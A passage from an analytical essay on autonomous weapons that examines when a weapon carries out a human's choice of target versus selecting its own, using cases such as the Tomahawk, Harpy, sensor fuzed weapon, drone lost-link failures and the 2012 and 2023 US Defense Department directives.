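Staying within limits set by others does not rule out discretion. A patrol leader has an assigned area, rules of engagement and a mission that somebody else chose, but still decides whom to shoot at. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) makes a related comparison with human reasoning, which psychologists call "bounded rationality" because people have limited information, time and mental capacity, though they still reason within those limits.

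The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin worked through the same point for judges. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because there is a ring of restriction around it. He then separated several senses of the word, using a sergeant as his example. A sergeant whose orders are to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because he must judge who is the most experienced. Someone also has discretion in a weak sense if nobody can review and reverse the decision. A sergeant who may take any five men he likes has discretion in a strong sense, because his orders give him no standard for choosing. (Jurists have kept arguing over which sense matters: *Dworkin as Quixote* objects that the writers Dworkin attacked usually meant a weak one.)

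Dworkin's senses of discretion help explain why people confuse the two meanings of "on its own". Losing the link gives a weapon something like his weak discretion of final authority, since nobody can now reverse what it does, but not the sergeant's freedom to take any five men. A drone under Presume has something close to that freedom among the vehicles that fit the description it was given, but that freedom came from the people who wrote the fallback.

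One obvious weakness of the comparison with soldiers is that soldiers can disobey. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) told diplomats that autonomous systems "will follow their programming every time", so a machine's limits may well be firmer than a soldier's. But firm limits don't reduce the number of possible targets inside them. The same paper also notes that soldiers have often held fire when they could lawfully have killed, and that autonomous weapons might lack this restraint. A program of the form "if the vehicle matches, attack" will attack every time the condition is met, so a weapon and a soldier with identical limits may behave quite differently within them.

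### Limits that are too wide

A weapon ordered to attack any vehicle in a province for a month has limits, and so does one that may attack a single vehicle type on one stretch of road for ten minutes. The argument applies equally to both because it depends only on there being a limit, wherever that limit lies.

The drone's box held three harmless or worthless objects that its software mistook for launchers, in 100 square kilometres. With the same software and the same density of such objects, a box of 2 square kilometres would contain 0.06 of them on average, or about one in every seventeen boxes, and a province of 10,000 square kilometres would contain 300.

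Limits on time work in a similar way, as Scharre and Horowitz show by comparing the American HARM missile with the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. Both destroy radars, and a loitering munition's sensor need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's. By their figures, the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew fire it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, so it can search for radars that nobody has located.

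Ammunition also limits how many mistakes a weapon can make. Scharre warned in a 2016 report on operational risk that an autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine was empty. The drone could make at most six such mistakes, and a munition that destroys itself could make only one, but a fault in shared software could cause the same mistake across a whole fleet.

Some writers define automatic weapons by their tight limits. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* classes naval guns such as the Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles, as merely "automatic" because they repeat "preprogrammed actions" within tight parameters and short time frames, in fairly controlled surroundings. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, would operate in open and changing surroundings. The drawback of this usage is that an autonomous weapon may follow preprogrammed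 rules just as strictly as a Phalanx does. But it does take into account how much of the world a weapon's rules let it act upon, which the argument that a weapon stays within its instructions leaves out.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that if the limits are too wide, people should set narrower ones. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well, and few things in the sky resemble a bomber. Scharre's report makes a similar allowance for attacks on military vehicles or undersea targets where no civilians are present, if people restrict the weapon enough in time and space. In those cases the safety comes from particular restrictions that somebody can inspect and criticise. A commander, or a person living in the area where the weapon operates, learns very little from knowing only that restrictions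 exist.

### Scharre's remarks to the UN meeting

Scharre himself did not draw the stronger conclusion. On 13 April 2015, two months after the essay appeared, he addressed governments meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, published the text as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). He said that an autonomous weapon would still operate under instructions and rules of engagement written by people, but that it would select and engage targets on its own.

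He thought uncrewed vehicles with no link at all could still carry out surveillance or strike fixed targets that people had approved beforehand, much as cruise missiles do. If new targets turned up during the mission, he thought a person could still approve them over a very slow connection, roughly that of a 56K dial-up modem from the 1990s.

The arithmetic supports his claim. A 56K modem carries at most 56,000 bits a second. A compressed still picture of 50 kilobytes is 400,000 bits, so it takes about seven seconds to send, and a coded "yes" or "no" takes a small fraction of a second. Live video at 2 million bits a second would need about 36 times the capacity. A crew that can do without video can also use a slower signal, which is harder to jam because the transmitter can put more energy into each bit. In many situations that look like a choice between a full link and none, a person can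 therefore still answer, if the target stays put for about ten seconds and a still picture is enough to judge it by.

Scharre made an exception for the case with no communications at all. He wrote that autonomous weapons "might be desirable" if militaries wanted to "hunt and strike mobile targets" under those conditions, or wanted a vehicle to defend itself. He listed this as one of three reasons for wanting them, along with speed and the fear that other countries would build them first. The permission set can identify a fixed target by its coordinates, but this generally doesn't work for a mobile target, because the coordinates are out of date by the time the vehicle arrives. Without a link, the set can only include a description of the target.

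Scharre had drawn the line in the same place in an earlier essay. He wrote that an uncrewed vehicle becomes an autonomous weapon if its makers let it hunt targets of opportunity, or fire in self-defence, after its link fails. He thought countries would inevitably have to decide whether to allow this. He also thought that giving a machine "wide latitude to hunt and destroy" required a great deal of trust in its recognition software, which would have to be free of errors and account for everything relevant to the attack.

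The US Navy had a weapon of this sort in the 1980s, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly beyond the horizon and search for Soviet ships. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. According to officers whose accounts Scharre reports, nobody had ever properly understood how to use it. American ships had no good way of locating Soviet ships, so their officers didn't know where to send the missile to search.

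## When a weapon carries out a choice and when it makes one

The anti-ship Tomahawk shared its airframe with the land-attack Tomahawk, which American ships and submarines still carry. In the 1980s, crews could not recall or redirect either missile after launch. The land-attack version flew to a place that planners had chosen, while the anti-ship version flew to a stretch of sea and searched it for a ship.

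A weapon may be used against a specific target, meaning a particular object, person or known group that a human chose before committing the weapon. It may also rely on a target profile, a description such as a radar signal or vehicle shape that the weapon matches against what its sensors detect. Many homing weapons involve both, because a pilot picks out an aircraft and the missile's seeker then looks for anything that resembles one. Finding a profile in a weapon's software therefore doesn't show whether a human or the weapon chose the target. That depends on how many things fitting the profile the weapon could reach, and on what the person who launched it knew about them.

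### A missile sent to a building

Froggett (1992), a retired commander who had helped manage the Navy's cruise missile program, described how the land-attack Tomahawk worked in the Gulf War of 1991. Planners ashore prepared each mission from maps, photographs and intelligence. The missile carried elevation maps of patches of ground along its route. As it crossed a patch, it measured the rise and fall of the land beneath it, matched that profile to the stored map, and corrected its course. Near the target, it compared camera images of the ground with stored pictures. The reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* puts the resulting accuracy at about 10 metres.

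None of this equipment recognised the target. In Froggett's words, the missile "flies to a point in space and blows up". The planners had chosen the building and judged it worth attacking, but they couldn't know who would be inside when the missile arrived. Scharre and Horowitz note that a cruise missile may fly for several hours, so the people who launch it have to rely on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the danger to civilians. The missile could also stray if the ground had changed too much since it was photographed, because the camera's picture would not match the stored one and the last correction would fail.

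According to Froggett's figures, about 85% of the Tomahawks hit their targets. *Cruise Missiles*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), described success as hitting the "intended aim points". That is a fair measure of how well a weapon carries out a choice, but not of whether the choice was good, because a missile that lands exactly on the coordinates of the wrong building still counts as a success.

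Replacing the missile with a drone makes little difference. Majumdar (2014) pointed out in *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft* that an uncrewed aircraft sent to bomb a fixed bunker would do the same job as a Tomahawk, except that it could make a second pass, go on to another target or fly home.

### A missile that finds its aircraft on arrival

An air-to-air missile can't use fixed coordinates, because its target is moving. Some of these missiles lock on before launch, when the fighter passes them data on the particular aircraft. Others lock on after launch. Scharre explains that a missile used this way has no data on the particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and looks for anything that meets its parameters.

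The pilot still knows which aircraft the missile is meant for. Pilots follow procedures designed to ensure that, when the seeker comes on, the only aircraft in its field of view are ones they intend to attack. The pilot carries out the choice of target by aiming and timing the shot, and the missile stores no record of that choice.

This works only while the pilot's knowledge is up to date. If the seeker comes on 40 seconds after launch, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second could be 10 kilometres from where the pilot last located it. If the target turns away while a friendly aircraft or an airliner crosses the area the seeker searches, the missile may find only the wrong aircraft, and by then the pilot can't call the missile back.

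### A bomb for a group of vehicles

The sensor fuzed weapon, whose guided form is the CBU-105, leaves a little more to be decided after release. A pilot sees a group of tanks or other military vehicles, decides to attack it and drops the bomb over it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bomb holds ten canisters, each with four copper discs, or "skeets". A skeet uses a laser and an infrared sensor to detect the shape and heat of a vehicle below, then fires downwards. If it finds no vehicle, it detonates at a preset time.

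The forty skeets cover an area of 460 by 150 metres, or about ten football pitches, according to Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited site. The pilot knows which group of vehicles is under attack but not which skeet will hit which vehicle. The bystanders most at risk are those in a civilian truck that has joined or is passing the column, since a truck also has a warm engine and the shape of a vehicle.

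Skeets can also fail mechanically. The Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of munition photographs, has a picture from April 2015 of a canister on the ground with two of its four skeets still attached. The entry also quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that these bombs wounded at least two civilians. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, an arms researcher, writes that submunitions of this type often do not fire when they find no suitable target and typically carry a self-destruct feature. This design should leave fewer live explosives than an ordinary cluster bomb would, though the photograph shows that it doesn't always work.

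In 2014 Scharre wrote that if a pilot dropped the bomb without having seen any vehicles, the bomb would be selecting its own targets. A year later, he and Horowitz wrote that the bomb would be useless if dropped this way, because it can't linger or search several kilometres of ground. Both claims can be right, because most such drops would hit nothing, but if one did hit a vehicle, no person would have chosen that vehicle.

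### A missile that searched for ships

Ships began carrying the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1982, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A Navy training text reproduced by Navy Advancement describes how a crew fired the missile in the general direction of an enemy warship, and the missile began searching with its radar at a programmed distance.

The officers Scharre cites remembered having no good way to aim it. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), which draws mostly on the naval historian Norman Friedman, gives a fuller account. The Navy built a network that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders, and cut the time a sighting usually took to reach the firing ship from several hours to less than one. So the crew generally had a particular ship in mind, but knew only where it had been when it was sighted.

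A warship at 30 knots covers about 56 kilometres in an hour. If the sighting was an hour old at launch and the missile then flew for half an hour, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of more than 21,000 square kilometres. Estimates of its course and speed narrowed this area, provided that the ship had not turned. The missile flew a search pattern to make up for the remaining error, and the fuel this used cut its effective range from about 450 nautical miles to 250. To stop the missile from attacking the first vessel it met, a receiver checked for radar emissions typical of the intended ship, which worked only if that ship had its radar on.

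In one simulation in the 1980s, Naval Gazing reports, 139 of these missiles produced the following results:

| What the missile hit | Number | Share of all missiles |
|---|---|---|
| The intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| A neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| None of these | 61 | 44% |

The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended ship. Of the 78 missiles that hit a ship, only 17 hit the one somebody had chosen. In the other 61 cases, the ship hit depended on which ships lay in the missile's path and how its seeker responded to them. Defenders of the missile could say that half of the missiles still hit some enemy vessel, and that the threat alone would have disrupted the Soviet fleet.

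This makes the anti-ship Tomahawk hard to classify under any definition based on human intention. The crew picked a ship, so by that standard the missile was carrying out their choice. But Scharre's 2018 slides, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, list it among fully autonomous weapons, and the simulation supports that classification. If other ships had been nearby, the same missile with the same instructions would have attacked different ones. The crew's choice settled the result about one time in eight, so there is little sense in which they chose the target.

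### A mine that releases a torpedo, and a radar hunter

Nobody chooses the particular ship that an encapsulated torpedo mine attacks. The mine sits underwater, and when a passing ship sets it off, it opens a capsule and releases a torpedo instead of exploding. The torpedo then homes in on a nearby vessel. Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that Russia and China had one such mine in service, the PMK-2, and that the United States had retired its own.

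The people who lay such a mine know where it is and what kind of traffic to expect. With an ordinary mine, they also know where the explosion will be, which is one reason debates about autonomous weapons usually leave mines out. With the torpedo, they don't know where the explosion will be. The torpedo may also home in on a ship other than the one that triggered the mine, if two are close together. Their information about the traffic also becomes more outdated the longer the mine stays in the water.

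The Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting munition, searches for targets instead of waiting for them, and its crew know only the general area where they expect radars to be. It may find nothing if the enemy keep their radars off. It may also dive on a decoy transmitter, or on a military radar beside a clinic, because its seeker follows the radar signal, which doesn't show what is nearby. Israel sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, and later built a version called the Harop. Scharre says a person selects the Harop's target.

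Two American projects would have left at least as much undecided. Majumdar describes Tacit Rainbow, which the US cancelled in 1991, as a missile that circled inside a designated box until it detected a hostile radar. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could search for launchers and tanks, would also have ranked what it found, attacked the highest-priority target and set its warhead to suit that target. People would have set the priorities in advance but would not have seen the objects the weapon ranked.

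### One seeker, two uses

The German *Zaunkönig* ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew found a ship, aimed and fired, and the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before it began homing. The crew had therefore chosen the ship, and homing only corrected their aim. Scharre and Horowitz point out that no captain would have launched the torpedo into empty ocean in the hope of meeting a ship, since this would have wasted it.

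A homing torpedo of the same sort can also sit in a capsule on the seabed. Its seeker can work as before, but nobody has chosen the ship. Scharre made this point about homing missiles and the Harpy, arguing that they differ in how people intend to use them and in "the decision in the mind of the human operator" who launches them.

The HARM homing missile has a range of 90 kilometres, and the Harpy has a range of 500, about five or six times as far. The Harpy can also stay in the air for 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long as the HARM. For hunting radars, the extra time probably matters more than the extra distance. An air-defence crew who switch on their radar for five minutes in every hour would probably escape a HARM fired on a guess, but a Harpy would have two or three chances to find them during its flight.

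Search area and flight time are easy to measure, which makes them attractive as the basis for a rule. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test of human control with three factors, which are time, geography and "discernment". It is much harder to check what the people launching a weapon know. An inspector can measure a missile's fuel tank but can't tell from the missile whether its crew will have seen a radar before they fire. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because doctrine and policy require it. A change of orders could make those weapons fully autonomous without any change to the hardware.

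### How search area affects mistakes

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much these limits matter. A munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 2 hours, and its sensor covers a strip 2 kilometres wide, so it searches 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 square kilometres. Every 50 square kilometres of countryside contains one harmless object that looks like the target, and the software mistakes 2% of these lookalikes for the target. A missile with the same software turns on its seeker over only 4 square kilometres.

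| | Searching munition | Aimed missile |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 400 sq km | 4 sq km |
| Lookalikes expected in that area | 8 | 0.08 |
| Share wrongly accepted | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong matches expected | 0.16 | 0.0016 |

A hundred of the munitions would make about 16 wrong matches, and a hundred of the missiles would probably make none. Engineers would have to cut the munition's error rate from 2% to 0.02% to make its wrong matches as rare as the missile's through software improvements alone.

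The launcher's knowledge also matters because it affects how often a real target is present. Suppose the software recognises a real target 80% of the time. If crews fire a hundred missiles at targets they have located, and 90 of the targets are still there, they can expect 72 correct strikes and almost no wrong ones. If they send out a hundred munitions on a hunch, and only 10 of the search areas contain a target, they can expect about 7 correct strikes and 14 wrong ones. (The number of wrong strikes is slightly below 16 because each munition can attack only once.) Two out of three strikes would be mistakes, even though the software still rejects 98% of the lookalikes.

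The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes lookalikes are spread evenly, but tractors gather on farms and lorries on roads. It treats each mistake as independent, but if the software mistakes one type of crane for a launcher, it will probably do so every time, in every munition that runs it. It also assumes the same error rate in rain, smoke and snow, and ignores enemy decoys. A munition that circles back over the same barn has another chance to misidentify it. Even a correct match doesn't make an attack acceptable, because the launcher may be in a school yard.

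Searching by area also makes little sense for a weapon that waits. A torpedo mine covers only the water around it, but ships come to it. If five harmless ships a day pass within range for 30 days and the mine wrongly accepts 2% of them as targets, the average would be three false alarms. The mine has only one torpedo, so it would fire at the first ship it wrongly accepted, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%.

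### Detecting and selecting

The US definitions distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Heather Roff, a researcher then at Arizona State University and Oxford, objected that nobody really knows what "select" means in these definitions and asked, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

Which weapons count as autonomous depends on what "select" means. The International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition, quoted in *Handle with Care* (2023), explains it as "search for or detect, identify, track, select". On this broad reading, an air-to-air missile that locks on after launch selects its target, because it searches for and detects the aircraft by itself. On the narrower American reading, the pilot has already selected the target. Official assurances also depend on the meaning of "select".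 In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV republished, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That would be a much larger promise on the broad reading than on the narrow one.

Whether detecting a target amounts to selecting it depends partly on what else is in the seeker's view. If the seeker turns on and detects only the aircraft the pilot meant to attack, the pilot has already made the selection. With three aircraft in view, the same operation in the same software determines which one the missile attacks. A definition can't distinguish these cases by listing functions, because the function is the same in both.

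Roff's research shows how hard it is to classify weapons by their equipment. She compiled a database of 284 deployed systems from five large arms exporters and recorded whether each had capabilities such as navigation, homing and target identification. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few, if any, could set goals or make plans. A HARM and a Harpy might score similarly by that measure. Roff also saw a trend towards giving weapons "vaguer tasks", which generally means giving them a profile instead of a specific target.

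The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) went further and argued that the "semi-autonomous" category already covers weapons that in effect pick their own targets. The US policy requires an operator to select such a weapon's targets, but it defines selection only as the determination that a target or specific group is to be engaged. Gubrud asked whether the operator could specify a target by name, type, location, physical description, or behavior. He also asked how a weapon chooses when it finds a group but can attack only some of it.

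Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then about to enter production. A video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed it steering around unexpected threats, finding an enemy fleet, identifying the one ship it would attack and planning its approach, all without contact with any person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud stressed that such a missile's identification of a target is never certain. Its computers score how well the signals from a ship match their database, and it attacks if the score passes a threshold. Designers can set the threshold high, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never attack anything.

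Gubrud's point about scores is correct, but it doesn't show that the missile chooses. If planners load a description of one particular ship and the missile attacks only when it finds a good match, its software is recognising a target that people chose. Misidentifying the ship would be a failure to carry out that choice, even though the distinction wouldn't matter to the victims. If planners load a description of a class of ship and the missile attacks any ship of that class it finds, the missile decides which ship to attack. Gubrud's questions about names and types matter more, because an outsider can't tell from the label "semi-autonomous" which kind of description the planners loaded.

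Gubrud proposed to drop the distinction between carrying out a choice and making one. Under what he called "autonomy without mystery", any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous, and if it does what its users wanted, that only means it hasn't malfunctioned yet. Scharre and Horowitz had already objected that counting homing munitions as autonomous would make autonomous weapons nearly three-quarters of a century old, and the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the fuss is about future weapons. A great advantage of his definition is that anyone can apply it without knowing what the operator intended. But it doesn't distinguish between a weapon that is out of its operator's reach and one that chooses its target, so a Tomahawk on its way to a bunker and a Harpy looking for a radar both count as autonomous. Gubrud then had to separate the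 two again, suggesting that a treaty could exempt missiles that guide themselves to coordinates but should never let autonomous systems seek "generic target classes".

### When a known group stops being known

The usual reply to critics like Gubrud is that a person who chooses a group of targets has still made a choice. Scharre defends the classification of the sensor fuzed weapon by arguing that the pilot has seen the vehicles and can judge whether that group is a proper target. If the pilot is willing to destroy all twelve tanks in a group, which skeet goes to which tank makes no difference to that judgement.

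This is convincing for twelve tanks in an open field, but it requires that the person had evidence about everything in the group and that the weapon can't reach much outside it. Both conditions become harder to meet as the group grows. Suppose a commander sends six munitions against an armoured division with 300 vehicles spread over 200 square kilometres. The division is known to be an enemy unit, but nobody has looked at all 300 vehicles. Some are parked in woods and others in villages, with civilian lorries in between. The munitions will select which six vehicles to hit, and that selection determines whether anyone nearby is in danger. Approving an attack on the division doesn't settle this for any particular vehicle.

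Movement can break up even a small group. A column of vehicles travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers the 460-metre length of the sensor fuzed weapon's footprint in about 41 seconds. A pilot who drops the bomb where the column was a minute ago may hit whatever vehicles were driving behind it.

Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, tested the US definition with the tank formation that scatters during the twenty minutes before a drone swarm arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the reconnaissance aircraft saw it, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That is nearly as large as the munition's search area in the calculation above. The drones' cameras also can't detect whether a tank belonged to the formation. The drones can check whether an object looks like a tank and whether it is inside the circle, which are both parts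 of a profile. Tan thinks that letting them hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original target, and that if the swarm then broke the law, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the strike was responsible.

He also notes that the Pentagon doesn't specify how tightly bounded a group has to be. Its own examples differ widely. In twenty minutes, a flotilla at 30 knots moves less than 19 kilometres, usually with few other ships around it, while a flight of aircraft at 250 metres a second could be 300 kilometres away. A sighting that still identifies the flotilla would be useless for the aircraft, yet the definition doesn't limit how old a sighting can be.

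Tan wants the Pentagon to expand the definition to deal with such cases. Under one possible rule, a group would count as specific only while somebody can still say where its members are. Scharre and Horowitz thought that weapons might one day recognise an individual tank or ship by its own signature, which would help if somebody had recorded the signature beforehand. Otherwise a scout has to keep the scattered tanks in view and send their positions to the drones, which requires a working link.

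## What a weapon may do after its link fails

When the scout's messages stop, each drone in the swarm can only follow the instructions its designers wrote for that situation. Engineers call these instructions lost-link logic, and they work in much the same way on a survey drone as on a weapon. The software detects that the link has failed, waits in case it comes back, and then starts a stored response.

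### Detecting the loss and waiting

A drone often can't distinguish jamming from a ridge blocking the signal or a broken antenna, because in each case messages stop arriving. The ground station sends a short signal, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on the drone. If the timer runs out, the software treats the link as lost, whatever the cause.

The length of the timer is a compromise. Suppose the station sends two heartbeats a second and ordinary fading destroys one in five. A drone that declares the link lost after five misses in a row, or 2.5 seconds, will raise about two false alarms an hour. If it waits for ten misses, it will raise one in about 1,700 hours, but after a real failure it will fly for 5 seconds under its old permissions with nobody able to stop it. (Real fading comes in bursts, so both false-alarm figures are optimistic.)

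The timer has to run on the drone, because the crew may not notice anything wrong if their video stays clear. The heartbeat also needs a code that an enemy can't forge, or false heartbeats would keep restarting the timer.

Most interruptions are short, so the usual next step is to wait. According to Fortune (2017), drones that lose contact typically hover until people restore the link. Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so they circle. Climbing can also help, since height extends the radio horizon, but it makes the drone easier to shoot down.

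### The stored response

If the link doesn't return before the wait ends, the drone carries out a response that someone loaded before launch. Common responses differ in what they need to work and, if the drone attacks, in who chose the target.

| Stored response | What it depends on | Who chose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep circling | Fuel and safe airspace | No attack |
| Return to base | Navigation and a safe route | No attack |
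| Land or ditch | An empty place to come down | No attack |
| Continue a reconnaissance route | Navigation | No attack |
| Strike a target chosen earlier | The target still being there | A person |
| Break off an attack | Enough height and time to pull out | No attack |
| Search for a target | Recognition software | The weapon |

Of these responses, only searching lets the weapon choose its own target. A designer can also combine responses. For example, a drone could circle for two minutes, continue to a bridge that planners chose, and fly home if cloud hides the bridge.

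Breaking off an attack is harder than the table suggests. Suppose a drone dives for 6 seconds, needs 2 seconds to pull out, and has a 2.5-second link-loss timer. It can abort only if the link fails in the first 1.5 seconds of the dive. If the link fails later, the drone will hit the target or the ground nearby, whatever response its designers stored. A rule that a weapon must abort when it loses contact would therefore have no effect for the last three quarters of this dive.

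### Two aircraft that did not come back

Stored responses can also fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that controllers lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter's program should have brought it back to base, but it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city.

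The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about 30 minutes according to IEEE Spectrum and 20 according to DefenceTalk. DefenceTalk also reports that air-defence commanders were about to send F-16 fighters. An admiral said they had reviewed their options but were "not close" to shooting the helicopter down.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the helicopter's failure to follow its program. Some reports, including Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010), also attribute the loss of contact to a software fault. If the same fault caused both, it cut the link and also stopped the helicopter from following the program meant for a lost link. Engadget also reports that the helicopter was programmed to circle rather than return to base, but it did neither.

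On 31 January 2017, US Army soldiers launched a Shadow RQ-7Bv2, a small unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and lost contact with it almost immediately, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). Its automatic return failed, and *Flying* reports that it stayed in the air for more than five hours, crossing New Mexico into Colorado. The Army searched near the base and concluded that the aircraft had probably crashed and broken up there. *Army Times* reported that a hiker found it on 9 February in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, with a wing missing.

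The Shadow had travelled more than 600 miles. Fortune gives its normal range as 77 miles, which is probably the reach of its ground station, because the aircraft clearly carried fuel for much more. In ordinary use, then, the need to maintain the link also kept the aircraft near its ground station. The Army investigated, but neither it nor the manufacturer, Textron, gave Flying magazine any explanation.

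Scharre compared the drone to a soldier who gets lost while practising land navigation at the same base. "He's not going to keep going and wander into Colorado," he told The Register in *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). The soldier would notice that something had gone wrong, but a program detects a problem only if somebody has written code to check for it.

Neither aircraft was armed, and neither gained any choice of target. Two cases don't give a failure rate, and DSIAC notes that drones lose communications fairly often, usually without ending up in another state. But these cases weaken the assurance that a weapon out of contact stays within its instructions, because people had set a limit beforehand and the aircraft broke it. A weapon in the wrong place can attack the wrong target. A munition allowed to attack any launcher in a certain valley is much more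 dangerous if it's in the next valley, where people live. The problem could plausibly arise with an armed aircraft. Engadget mentions that in September 2009 the US Air Force had to bring down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers, a type that can carry missiles, in Afghanistan.

### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense covered lost links in one sentence of its 2012 directive, which applied to semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". Designers had to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon would not select and engage any target or target group that an authorised operator had not already selected.

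The rule still allowed a drone to bomb a bridge that planners had chosen, or to finish an attack on a gun that its crew had marked. In the example of one drone with three programs, Drop and Wait comply with this rule, but Presume does not. The rule also covered "degraded" communications. A link that delivers commands ten seconds late hasn't failed completely, but it's too slow to call off a six-second dive.

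The sentence did not cover missiles fired from a crewed fighter, because the fighter is not an unmanned platform, or autonomous weapons, which went through a separate approval process. The whole directive excluded mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. It's unclear whether a loitering munition launched by a soldier counted as "onboard" an unmanned platform, since the munition and the platform are the same object.

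The 2012 directive also allowed exceptions to this policy. A weapon that fell outside it needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A drone designed to hunt for new targets after losing its link could be approved this way. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the review, except for its legal part.

### What replaced it in 2023

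The 2023 directive, which replaced the 2012 one, omits the sentence and doesn't explain why. Breaking Defense wrote that the new version grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

Much of the old rule survives in the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a drone with a fallback like Presume is an autonomous weapon whenever that fallback takes over. The Department of Defense requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, unless the autonomous mode qualifies for one of a few exemptions. A drone that hunts launchers after losing contact still needs two approvals from officials, as it did in 2012.

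But the explicit duty on designers is gone, and more now depends on the word "intended". Suppose a manufacturer leaves an old search mode in a drone's software, and nobody plans to use it. Under the 2023 definition, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If a fault like the Fire Scout's started the search mode when the link dropped, the drone would do what the 2012 sentence required designers to prevent.

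The department can reply that a broader duty covers this case. Weapons must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and the 2023 glossary lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the causes of failure. This duty applies to more weapons than the 2012 sentence did, including autonomous ones and missiles on crewed aircraft. But it is looser, because in the glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The 2012 sentence named one behaviour that a tester could look for.

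The 2023 directive also widened an exemption for supervised defensive weapons. In 2012, an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor did not need senior review if it defended an installation or vehicle with people in it. The exemption now also covers weapons stationed away from the installation they protect, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Many of these weapons' operators can supervise them only through a link.

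By definition, the operators of such a weapon must be able to step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even "in the event of a weapon system failure". Communications failures count as system failures, so a strict reading would have the weapon stop picking targets as soon as nobody can reach it. But a commander whose ships are under attack will not want the defences to switch themselves off because a jammer has cut the link. A manufacturer might argue that a backup radio is enough to meet the requirement, and the directive doesn't settle whether it is.

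### The duty to stop or ask

Another rule in both versions bears on lost links and covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints to the timeframe.

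It also changes "seek" to "obtain". A weapon that requested input, received no answer and carried on would arguably have complied with the older wording, but it would not comply with the newer one. A weapon can't obtain input when its link is down, so it must stop if it can't stay within its limits.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) argues that this duty extends human judgement beyond the design stage, because it brings an operator back in when an engagement goes wrong.

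The interpretation in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* is right while the link works, but it no longer applies once the link fails, because all that remains is an instruction to stop that people wrote at the design stage.

More fundamentally, the duty limits where and when a weapon attacks, but not who selects the target. A weapon triggers the duty only by failing to meet the constraints, not by losing its link. If a radar hunter has no link but is inside its search area with an hour of permitted flight left, it complies fully when it dives on a radar that no person picked.

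A weapon must also determine whether it is within its limits. If an enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the link, the weapon must estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows during flight. Suppose its search area is a square 10 kilometres on each side and its position is uncertain by 1 kilometre. To be sure of staying inside, it must keep its estimated position at least 1 kilometre from every edge, which leaves 64 of the 100 square kilometres. With an uncertainty of 5 kilometres, no usable area is left, and the weapon should stop searching.

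### Losing permissions quickly and regaining them slowly

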